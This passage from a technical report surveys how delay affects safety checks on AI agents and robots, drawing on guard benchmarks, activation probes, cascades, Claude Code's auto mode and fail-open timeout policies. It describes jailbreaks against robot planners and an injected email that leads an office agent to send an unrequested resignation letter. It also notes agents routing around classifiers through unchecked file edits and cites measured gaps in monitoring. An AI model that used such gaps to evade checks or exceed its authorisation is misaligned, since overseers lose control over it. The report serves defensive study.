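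Large separation distances take up floor space and cause more stops. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a factory robot recalculated its stop zone every 0.1 seconds, enlarging it as the robot sped up and shrinking it as it slowed down. Even with this adjustment, safety monitoring added 11% to production time.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the first part of the standard, for manufacturers, excludes household products, applications on mobile platforms and robots that serve the public. The office robot would probably be excluded, but the same arithmetic applies to it.

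### When stopping is unsafe

Blocking an action is often the wrong response in a moving car. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, simulates a language model steering a car at a constant 10 metres a second. In one scene, the nearest obstacle is 26 metres away, so the car would reach it in 2.6 seconds. The car would travel 15.7 of those metres during a 1.57-second check. If the check then only blocked the steering command, the car could still hit the obstacle.

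Their guard therefore supplies a replacement action. For each proposed action, it estimates how close the car would come to an obstacle or the edge of the road if the car did everything possible to avoid them afterwards. If the car could stay clear, the guard allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the action that keeps the car furthest from danger. Pandya and colleagues trained a language model with about one billion parameters to do this, using the outcomes of simulated drives.

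A guard like this still needs its answer early. A turn that avoids an obstacle 26 metres away may be too late at 10 metres, so every delay leaves more situations with no safe action.

### Conversation

Voice agents have a deadline because people answer one another quickly. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), Stivers and colleagues measured replies to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about 0.2 seconds. To match this, an agent would have to recognise the end of the question, compose a reply and start speaking in that time. A 0.15-second check would take up three-quarters of the gap, and a 1.57-second check would last almost eight times as long.

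Missing this deadline is rarely dangerous, but the caller may think the agent has not heard and start speaking again. Unlike a moving robot, the agent can fill the wait by saying that it is looking something up while a slower check examines its proposed tool call. The tight deadline therefore applies more to its first words than to its actions.

### Six guardrails for embodied agents

The October 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares six checks designed for or adapted to robots, using 300 safe and 300 unsafe tasks in a simulated home. The unsafe tasks cover ten kinds of danger, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. Either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2 turns each instruction into a sequence of steps chosen from 17 skills.

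The researchers applied five jailbreaks to the unsafe tasks. Three are versions of BadRobot, which use the fictional setting and the other fixed techniques described earlier. RoboPAIR, the automated rewording, runs for up to ten rounds, guided by scores from another model. POEX adds a short string of text that a program optimised against a different model.

AgentSpec's fixed rules and RoboSafe's language model, both introduced earlier, judge each action just before the robot performs it. The other four checks run before the robot moves:

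- Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are fine-tuned models that classify either the instruction or the finished plan, with or without a camera image.
- RoboGuard uses a language model to adapt general safety rules to the scene, tests the plan against them, and asks for a new plan if it finds a violation.
- MADRA has several language model agents debate the instruction before the robot plans anything.

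The table gives the versions of Llama Guard and EMBGuard that read only the instruction, but the guard time range covers all versions of both.

| Check | Attacks ending in harm (GPT-4o) | Attacks ending in harm (DeepSeek) | Safe tasks blocked (DeepSeek) | Guard time per safe task (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.74% | 41.91% | – | – |
| AgentSpec | 35.55% | 31.56% | 3.68% | 0.00 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 20.10% | 17.69% | 2.68% | 0.12–0.60 s |
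| EMBGuard | 19.72% | 17.47% | 18.06% | 0.12–0.60 s |
| RoboGuard | 23.85% | 23.70% | 3.34% | 7.59 s |
| MADRA | 13.41% | 24.60% | 5.67% | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | 5.75% | 15.07% | 74.92% | 22.81 s |

Llama Guard offers the best balance. It cut harm by more than half with one quick model call and blocked fewer than 3% of safe tasks. AgentSpec was faster, but with GPT-4o it left three-quarters of the harm because its rules did not cover most of the attacks.

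RoboSafe's strong protection is much less impressive given how many safe tasks it blocked. With GPT-4o, it blocked 91% of them, so the robot completed only 11.33%, compared with 64.77% without a guard. A robot that refused every instruction would cause no harm and need no checking time. RoboSafe's result therefore provides only weak evidence on whether 23 seconds of reasoning helps a guard tell safe tasks from dangerous ones.

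MADRA's advantage also depended on the planner. Its harm rate almost doubled when DeepSeek replaced GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that MADRA's debates are more sensitive to the exact wording of an attack, which is tailored to the planner in some of the jailbreaks.

Adding a camera image made both learned guards miss more attacks. EMBGuard's miss rate on instructions rose from 33% to 64% with GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that ordinary household scenery distracts the guard from the malicious words. But images also reduced false alarms, so the guards may have missed more attacks partly because they became less likely to flag any input.

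The study also shows that a fast check can stop an attack late. Wang and colleagues compared how long each intercepted attack ran with how long the same task took without a guard. Llama Guard stopped attacks after 2% to 6% of the unguarded time when it checked the instruction, and after 30% to 88% when it checked the plan, because the robot had to finish planning first. AgentSpec's rules took almost no time to run, but it intercepted attacks after 51% to 115% of the unguarded time. By then the robot had finished planning and performed some of the actions.

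These timings are for a guard that checks whole skills, such as opening a door or picking up an object. Each skill may involve hundreds of motor commands, so the timings do not show whether a guard could check every command in time. Liu and colleagues argue that large models are too slow to do so.

Wang and colleagues do not say whether the simulated home pauses while a guard runs. It probably does, since Jung and colleagues note that simulators normally pause while a model is working, and the benchmark reports no missed deadlines. If so, the benchmark measures how long the guards take but not what happens when a verdict comes too late. For example, a real pan would keep heating during the 23 seconds RoboSafe takes, which a paused simulation would not show.

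## Making checks cheaper and fewer

Developers reduce checking time in four main ways. They exempt low-risk actions, reuse computation that the agent's model has already done, save slow checks for doubtful cases, and do part of the work before the agent starts. Each method gives up some protection or flexibility.

### Checking fewer actions

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its *auto mode*, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers that decide which actions need a verdict:

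- Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because programmers can review them with version control, software that records every change.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including web requests, file changes outside the project and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

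Most actions fall into the first two tiers, where the classifier does not run and so adds no delay. But a harmless-looking tool can do the same damage as a dangerous one. In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues stress-tested auto mode and found that agents routinely used file edits, which the classifier does not check, to do what they could have done with shell commands. For example, an agent could add a harmful line to a script that an automatic process runs later.

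User-written exemptions can be much broader. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any program. Auto mode suspends these broad rules because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

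A check can also miss actions because of its position. *guardscope* lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and identifies which ones a check covers from each of several positions. The table shows four of these positions. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs go through it to open files and network connections.

| Position of the check | Paths it always checks | What it can inspect |
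|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 of 15 | The full request |
| Gateway that handles all calls to tool servers | 3 of 15 | The full request |
| Inside the agent's own software | 5 of 15 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 of 15 | File paths and network addresses, but not the tool or the task |

Five paths bypass every check outside the kernel, so combining such checks does not help. One such path is a program that keeps running in the background. A check in the agent's software can approve the launch but cannot control what the program does afterwards. In a test with 15 actions, a gateway and an in-agent check together covered all the tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked.

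The kernel's advantage was smaller in practice than in the table. ActPlane, a kernel-level product, checked seven of the 15 test actions and missed every tool call because it intercepts only certain operations. The tests used four of the 15 paths, and the rest of the table comes from analysing the designs.

A fast check on the office agent's email tool therefore does little good if the agent can open a network connection and send the same data that way. Closing unchecked routes is often better than trying to check them. In the *guardscope* tests, a setting that blocked all direct network connections stopped both attempts to use one, without needing a model to judge them.

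### Reusing the model's own computation

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that works on the internal vectors, or activations, that the agent's model produces anyway. It avoids two of the main costs of a separate guard, which are sending the data elsewhere and reading the whole history again. The simplest kind computes

probability of harm = σ(w · x + b)

Here *x* is the list of internal values for the current token, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a probe on every layer takes about 2 × layers × width operations per token, where width is the number of values per layer.

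*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much computation the probe needs for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. With the paper's figures of 46 layers and a width of 4,096, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so even a small one with a billion parameters needs about 2 billion, more than 5,000 times as many.

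A probe is harder to train than to run, because each training conversation is labelled harmful or harmless as a whole, but the probe has to score every token, often before anything harmful has appeared. If every token in a harmful conversation were treated as harmful, the probe would learn to flag innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight in training to the passages that the probe scores as most harmful. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word cannot raise an alarm.

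Researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much larger and needs more compute. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

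The production system runs the probe on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The system uses about a fortieth of the computation of the team's earlier design, which ran one large classifier on every exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts against it and found one serious vulnerability.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as a language model judge at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Long inputs are a particular problem for probes, though. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average.

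Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but it gives a long harmless text many more chances to trigger a false alarm. One such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team's chosen design averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. However, it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, about twice the miss rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge.

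Both teams tested misuse of chat models, where the user is the attacker and the request is about something harmful. An attack on an agent can instead involve a normally harmless action, such as sending an email. The resignation letter is a problem only because the user never asked for it. Neither team showed that a probe can detect this kind of mismatch between what an agent does and what the user asked for. Liu and colleagues also question whether a change in a robot model's internal vectors reliably predicts unsafe behaviour, and they note that probes require access to the model's internals and may not transfer to another model.

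Probes are still promising for robots that turn images directly into movements without a written plan, and a probe would add almost no computing time.

### Cascades

A *cascade* runs a cheap check on every action and a slow check only on the cases that the cheap one cannot settle. If the cheap check takes *L1*, the slow one takes *L2*, and a share *p* of actions needs both, then

expected latency = L1 + p × L2

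worst-case latency = L1 + L2

Suppose a 10-millisecond classifier sends 5% of actions to a 600-millisecond judge. The average check takes 40 milliseconds, a fifteenth of the time the judge takes alone. But one check in 20 takes 610 milliseconds, slightly longer than with the judge alone. Whenever more than 1% of actions go to the judge, the 99th percentile includes the slow check, so the cascade can greatly reduce average latency without reducing tail latency. A robot with a 20-millisecond control period could wait for the classifier but not for the judge.

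*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade designed to stop prompt injections. A small learned classifier uses the origin of each part of a tool call, such as the user's request or an incoming email, to estimate the probability that the call is malicious. The cascade allows the call if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and passes anything in between to a lookup table. The table allows known values from trusted sources, such as the account number of a regular supplier, and a language model judges whatever remains.

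The judge handles cases like a request to pay the bill in a file that contains an unfamiliar account number. The number comes from the same place whether the supplier or an attacker wrote it, so the faster layers cannot distinguish the two cases. The judge compares the payment with the user's request and looks for signs of planted instructions in the file. It can still miss a fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one.

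Each judge call takes 1.2 seconds, and the average run contains two actions that need a verdict, so judging both would take 2.4 seconds. The cascade calls the judge for only 3.1% of actions, so the expected time is 2 × 0.031 × 1.2, or about 0.07 seconds per run. Sequeira and colleagues report 0.073 seconds. The table compares this with the time for a version that uses rules instead of the learned classifier, calculated the same way.

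| Design | Actions sent to the judge | Judge time per run | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier first | 3.1% | 0.073 s | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Rules first | 31.0% | about 0.74 s | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Judge alone | 100% | 2.40 s | 98.0% | 95.4% |

The cascade with the learned classifier is about as accurate as the judge alone and more than 30 times faster on average. The time saved depends on the agent's work. The banking agent needed the judge for 1% of its actions and the shopping agent for 15%, because shopping agents often have to use details from web pages that outsiders control. Even if the judge is needed for only 3.1% of actions, a task with 20 actions has a 47% chance of at least one 1.2-second wait, assuming the cases are independent.

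The learned classifier also needs a lot of training data. Sequeira and colleagues built a set of 5,380 runs, including 2,081 successful attacks. When they trained the system on this set and tested it on tasks from other benchmarks, the share of harmless runs it allowed fell from 96.4% to 64.4%. In the new tasks, the agent often had to get details such as account numbers from a file because the user hadn't given them, and this resembled an injection. The version with rules allowed 79.1% of the harmless runs, but in the original test it had used the judge ten times as often. A cascade can therefore lose much of its advantage when the agent's tasks change.

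### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Claude Code's auto mode also uses a cascade for the actions that reach its classifier. A fast filter outputs a single token, yes or no, and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model checks it again, reasoning in writing before it decides. Both stages use almost the same input, so the second can reuse stored results from the first and spends most of its time writing.

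The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Leaving out the agent's explanations and the tools' outputs shortens the input and keeps most planted text away from the classifier. But without them, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up.

Anthropic measured the two stages on real tool calls by its employees, real cases where the agent went beyond what the user authorised, and synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company.

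| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also released about 11% of the overreaching actions that the fast filter had caught. With only 52 real cases, that is about five actions, but the synthetic test shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Such a cascade cannot have a lower miss rate than its first stage, because the reasoning stage never receives the actions that the filter lets through.

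In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, which is related to the request but not authorised by it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its side effects. It has since strengthened the classifier after outside attack tests, so these error rates may no longer be current.

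Even a false positive rate of 0.4% gives about a 33% chance of at least one wrong block in 100 harmless calls, if the errors are independent. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets it try a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decisions to a person.

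### A person as the last stage

People are the slowest stage of a cascade and not necessarily the most accurate. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

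The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

Tiredness or habit seems to be part of the reason. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In normal use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work. This suggests that people review more carefully when requests are less frequent and concern larger decisions, although they may also have more reason to disagree with a plan.

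The comparison probably understates how well people would do in an important job. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But even if careful engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. The study does not test people who review only the few cases that a classifier has flagged, with an explanation of the danger. That would be a fairer test of human review as a last stage. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

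### Calculating risks in advance

Some checks are slow because they predict what might happen next. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does most of this work before the agent starts. One of its examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

ProbGuard describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of these facts is a *state*. ProbGuard uses recorded runs to estimate how likely the robot is to move from one state to another. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard combines these probabilities to estimate the chance that the robot will stay safe from its current state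 onwards, and steps in when that chance falls below a threshold.

This calculation takes 430 milliseconds on average. But the probabilities do not change while the robot is working, so ProbGuard can calculate every state's answer in advance and store it in a table. Looking up an answer takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest models, 13 for 8 states, 28 for 16 states and under 50 for 32 states. Every extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so a table that covers many kinds of danger quickly becomes large.

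The table ignores everything outside the chosen facts. If those facts don't include whether a fire exit is clear, ProbGuard estimates the same risk whether or not the robot is about to block it. The method also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. An attack could also make the estimates wrong, because a robot following an attacker's instructions may not behave as it did in the recorded runs.

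In household tests, the unguarded agent caused an unsafe outcome in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping the agent whenever its estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe outcomes to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks. Warning the agent and letting it revise its plan worked better overall, with 14.1% unsafe outcomes and 47.7% of tasks completed. But each warning requires the language model to run again, which takes much longer than the table lookup.

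Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator, where each check took about 100 milliseconds. They suggest running the check once every ten control cycles, or roughly once a second. At the only threshold that gave no false alarms, ProbGuard warned of one collision 12.6 seconds ahead but of another only 0.34 seconds ahead. A check that runs once a second could miss the second warning. A stricter threshold extended the second warning to 23.9 seconds but raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

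Other methods calculate a region of safe positions and speeds in advance, so the robot only has to check whether it is still inside. According to *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026), the memory and computation this requires grow steeply with the number of dimensions. A table with 100 steps per dimension would need 10,000 entries for two dimensions and a trillion for the positions of a six-jointed arm.

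Developers can also translate written rules into fast checks before a robot starts, as *LabGuard* (2026) does for laboratory robots. In simulation, its checks intervened in at most 0.5% of cases and did not reduce task success. This is good evidence that the checks rarely disrupt the robots' work, but it does not measure how many dangers they would catch.

### Two-speed monitors for robots

A robot needs some checks in every control period, but it may need to reinterpret the scene much less often. Liu and colleagues therefore propose using simple geometric checks to enforce hard limits in every control period and a large model to review the situation less often, with extra reviews when something looks unusual.

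For the mobile robot with the cart, for example, a large model could recognise a fire exit in the camera image and mark the floor in front of it as forbidden. A fast controller would then only have to keep the cart out of that area, without having to recognise the exit itself. CORE, the system in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), works similarly. A compressed version of Gemma 3 27B derives safety rules from the scene, other software locates the relevant areas, and a controller enforces the limits.

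CORE's fast layer uses a *control barrier function*, which limits how quickly the robot may approach a forbidden area. In a simple case, if *h* is the distance to the area and *α* is a chosen constant, the rule is

approach speed ≤ α × h

With *α* set to 1 per second, a robot half a metre from the area may approach at up to 0.5 metres a second, and at the boundary it must stop approaching. At each control period, the controller solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the robot's proposed command. Safe movements go through unchanged. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that in simulation CORE prevented most of the violations that the researchers steered the robot towards, far more than generic rules written beforehand did.

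AESOP, another system in the survey, allows for the delay of a slow language model. A fast monitor on board the robot flags anything unusual, and the language model then chooses a fallback, such as going to a safe place. Until the model returns its choice, the controller moves the robot only in ways that keep every fallback within reach, which restricts its movement during the wait. AESOP reached a safe area in every test scenario, much more often than a planner that ignored the model's delay.

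The remaining weakness is a danger that only the slow model can recognise. The fast controller can enforce an existing limit, but it cannot identify a newly arrived object as hazardous. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) puts monitors that reason about meaning at about one review per second, and warns that a collision may happen while they are still diagnosing a problem. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel 1.5 metres between reviews. The geometric limits therefore have to be cautious enough to cover hazards that the slow model has not yet identified, which slows the robot even when nothing is wrong.

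## Running checks in parallel and handling late verdicts

Some checks are too slow to run before every action but can run alongside the agent. In *blocking* execution, the agent waits for the verdict before it starts its next step. In *parallel* execution, the check and the step start together. If the check takes *C* seconds and the step takes *S* seconds, then

blocking time = C + S

parallel time = the longer of C and S

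If an agent takes 3.75 seconds per step and a check takes 0.6 seconds, blocking execution takes 4.35 seconds per step. Parallel execution takes 3.75 seconds, so the check adds no delay. Running the two in parallel always saves the shorter of the two times, so a robot with a 20-millisecond control period would save only 20 milliseconds with the same check.

Developers can also run several checks on the same input at once, so that together they take only as long as the slowest one. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends this for checks that spend most of their time waiting for outside models. Running checks in parallel may not help if they depend mainly on the processor, and it can give wrong results if one check alters the input, because the outcome then depends on which check finishes first.

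### A race between the check and the agent

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, runs input checks alongside the agent by default. *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time a check flags the input. Developers can instead make the agent wait for the check, which OpenAI recommends when starting the agent early is too costly or risky.

The office agent shows how the race can go wrong. Suppose a check examines each email in parallel as the agent opens it (the times are invented):

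| Time | Agent | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Opens the planted email | Starts reading the same email |
| 0.4 s | Decides to send the resignation letter | Still working |
| 0.5 s | Sends the letter | Still working |
| 0.6 s | Starts on the out-of-office reply | Returns "block" |

The check reached the correct verdict after the chief executive had already received the letter. A parallel check fails this way whenever it takes longer than the agent needs to complete its first harmful action. A 0.6-second check will usually finish in time if the agent thinks for several seconds before each action, but it may finish too late if a developer replaces the agent's model with a faster one.

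The SDK's standard input checks would not help here, because they examine only the user's original request, which was harmless. A check on the email tool itself would be better, since the SDK lets developers attach checks to individual tools and runs them before every call. However, these checks cover only functions that the developer has defined in a certain way, not the built-in tools for running shell commands or controlling a computer.

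### Holding back what cannot be undone

A safer compromise is to let the agent keep reading and reasoning while the check runs, but hold any irreversible action until the verdict arrives. If the agent needs *R* seconds to get ready to act, the check delays it by *C* − *R* seconds, or not at all if the check finishes first. In the example above, the agent would have held the letter for 0.2 seconds, and the check would then have blocked it.

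*MobileGrail* builds this idea into its definition of a deadline. Its guard may block at any step in a window leading up to a violation, but it must block by the step that commits the violation. The office agent could open the planted email and even draft the letter, as long as the guard blocked the agent before it sent the letter.

A check on the action itself has less time to run in parallel, because it cannot start until the agent proposes the action. The guard can still read the task history in advance if a proxy copies the agent's events to the guard's software as they happen, as in *AgentDoG 1.5*.

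Engineers have built similar mechanisms to make agents faster. In *speculative execution*, software guesses the agent's next tool call and starts it before the main model issues it. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) allows this only for tools that change nothing or whose changes can be undone. *TomasuLLM* (2026) hides the effects of a guessed action until the main model issues the same action. *AOSpec* (2026) runs guesses in isolated copies of the agent's environment and excludes any action whose effects it cannot isolate. These systems wait for the main model to confirm a guess, but could wait for a security verdict in much the same way.

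*SPECMEM* (2026) estimates how much speed this caution loses. In simulated streams of 400 tool calls, 45% of the calls had side effects that the agent could not reverse. The system held all of these and let the others start early. About 41 correct guesses per stream lost their head start, while about 214 harmless ones kept it. No harmful call ran early, but this follows from the design, which never lets a call start early if it is labelled as having such side effects.

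Real labels are less dependable. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how hard their effects are to reverse. They put 333 in the lowest class, which includes tools that only read, and 115 in the highest, which includes anything that sends content to outsiders. They could compare these labels with the makers' own descriptions for 481 tools, and the two disagreed on 118. A gate that trusted the makers' descriptions would have let 20 tools run freely that it would have held under the new labels. The new labels are themselves only drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the other tools as harder to reverse.

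Even reading can do irreversible damage, because an agent can leak private data in the address of a web page it requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on recorded runs from two benchmarks, in which they could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. A gate that held only actions that change something would have caught 18 of these attacks. A gate that also held web requests made after the agent had read any data would have caught all 29, while holding 1,904 of 8,761 harmless calls instead of 1,895. By this estimate, about 78% of harmless calls could run without waiting for a verdict. However, the recordings come from a single model, and they did not test how an agent would behave after a hold.

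*SAVE-WAM* (2026) describes a robot that checks its next group of movements while it is still performing the current one. Because the check runs early, it uses a slightly older view of the scene than a check made just before the movement would, but it usually finishes in time, so the robot rarely has to pause. It tests whether the planned movements still suit the scene, but not whether an attacker has influenced them. A security check could run during the same time if it were fast enough.

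### Undoing the damage

When an action has already run, the agent may be able to reverse it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate ordinary apps, distinguishes three cases. An agent can fully reverse some actions, such as ticking a box on a form it has not submitted. It can offset others, for example by sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. It cannot reverse or offset a completed payment or the deletion of an archived account.

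Offsetting actions come from 1980s database research, and engineers call the method the *saga pattern*. Each step of a long job has a matching action that compensates for it, and if the job fails, the software runs these actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply the method to agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the job, and STRATUS has a separate undo agent that works back through a list of completed actions. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) include a way to roll back changes. The survey also warns that an agent restarted after a failure may repeat an action it has already completed, such as a payment.

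Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The software must have a full record of that state, the agent's user must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An emailed resignation letter fails the last condition as soon as the chief executive reads it. The agent can send an apology, and the executive may well accept it, but an apology would be useless if the email had contained a password.

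In the same study, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's change. Merging the versions preserved edits to separate paragraphs, but the software could not resolve overlapping edits.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) measures how well agents can repair damage. The paper's system, also called AIR, looks for harm after each action. Developers write rules in ordinary language, and each rule specifies a tool, a condition to look for and instructions for repair. When the agent uses that tool, the agent's own language model inspects the environment to decide whether the condition holds. If it does, the agent carries out the repair and abandons its original task. AIR then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

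The researchers gave dangerous tasks to three kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5. The table shows the number of tasks in which the agent caused harm.

| Agent | Harmful incidents | Detected | Repaired | Average time to detect | Average time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot in a simulator | 143 | 143 | 134 | 8.6 s | 22.2 s |
| Browser agent | 47 | 44 | 43 | 11.7 s | 25.9 s |
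| Coding agent | 567 | 542 | 122 | 6.9 s | 10.5 s |

Xiao and colleagues considered only about a fifth of the incidents repairable, and the coding agent repaired all of them. They marked 18 of the 25 types of incident as irreversible, including posting private files online and deleting private files. That may be too pessimistic, since some of the other irreversible types involve faulty code that a programmer could presumably rewrite.

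The household results look much better, but they depend on what counts as a repair. In one example, the robot pours coffee onto a television that is on. AIR has the robot turn off the television and clean up the liquid, which makes the room safe again. With a real television, the coffee could cause a short circuit or a shock during the 8.6 seconds before detection, and wiping it up would not repair the electronics.

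AIR also slows down safe tasks. It increased the average time from 27.4 to 39.6 seconds for household tasks and from 64.8 to 90.6 seconds for browser tasks, although it raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a small, fast model in parallel and adding a short pause between steps, so that the model can interrupt the agent before its next action.

When harm is irreversible, AIR helps mainly by preventing repeats. When the researchers ran the same 100 household tasks three times and kept the new rules between rounds, incidents fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2. Because the tasks didn't change, this is only weak evidence that the rules would prevent new kinds of accident.

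### When a verdict comes late

If an agent holds an action and no verdict arrives, a *fail-open* system lets the action proceed and a *fail-closed* system blocks it.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building company agents, fails open by default. A company can connect an outside security service, which receives the details of every tool call before the agent makes it. According to Microsoft, if the service does not answer in less than one second, the agent behaves as if the answer were "allow". In Microsoft's sample request, the agent is about to email a customer with a blind copy to a hacker's address. A service that took 1.1 seconds to detect the address would be too late to stop the email.

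Administrators can choose to block the action instead, according to Microsoft's set-up guide. Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, the documentation for one such security service, confirms that this choice takes effect after one second.

An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the service's latency follows a lognormal distribution, a common model for times that are usually short but occasionally long. If *m* is the median latency, *s* the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the latency) and *T* the time limit, then

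share of late verdicts = 1 − Φ(ln(T / m) / s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With a median of 0.6 seconds, a spread of 0.5 and a limit of one second, about 15% of verdicts arrive late. The typical check finishes with 0.4 seconds to spare, yet a task with ten tool calls has about an 81% chance of at least one late verdict, if the delays are independent. To reduce late verdicts to 1%, the company would have to cut the median to about 0.31 seconds or extend the limit to about 1.9.

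Late verdicts change the whole system's error rates. Suppose the service blocks 1% of harmless actions and misses 10% of dangerous ones when its verdicts arrive on time, and that harmless and dangerous actions are equally likely to get a late verdict.

| Policy | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 24% | 0.8% |
| Fail-closed | 8.5% | 16% |

Failing open more than doubles the miss rate, and failing closed makes false alarms 16 times as common. False alarms are usually the smaller problem for an office agent, because it can retry a blocked action a few seconds later but cannot recall a leaked document. If the security service goes down for an hour, however, a fail-closed agent cannot do any work that needs approval.

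Developers can set different timeout policies for different actions or roles. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes blocking high-risk actions when a check times out and letting lower-risk ones proceed with a mandatory record. It also proposes switching the whole system to a restricted mode after repeated timeouts. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a commercial product that sets the policy separately for each of an agent's roles. By default, the product lets unchecked actions run, but it first saves a record of the missed check to disk. Its documentation recommends changing the default to fail-closed for every role in which the product is meant to block actions.

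An agent should also know whether a check has refused its action or is only late. When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, proposes an action that would cross the limits of its protected workspace, a second agent reviews it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that after a refusal, Codex is told not to pursue the same result by another route. After a timeout, it is told that the delay alone does not prove the action unsafe. Otherwise, an agent might abandon legitimate work whenever a review timed out.

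### Robots that cannot simply stop

Blocking is harder to define for a machine that is already moving. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot control system that halts all actions if its safety layer fails, and acknowledges that halting could itself cause failures in time-critical work. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) instead approves a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or returning to a marked safe position. If the check fails, the robot may still take these actions but may not continue its mission. For example, the office robot could set down the cart and wait, but could not keep pushing it towards the fire exit.

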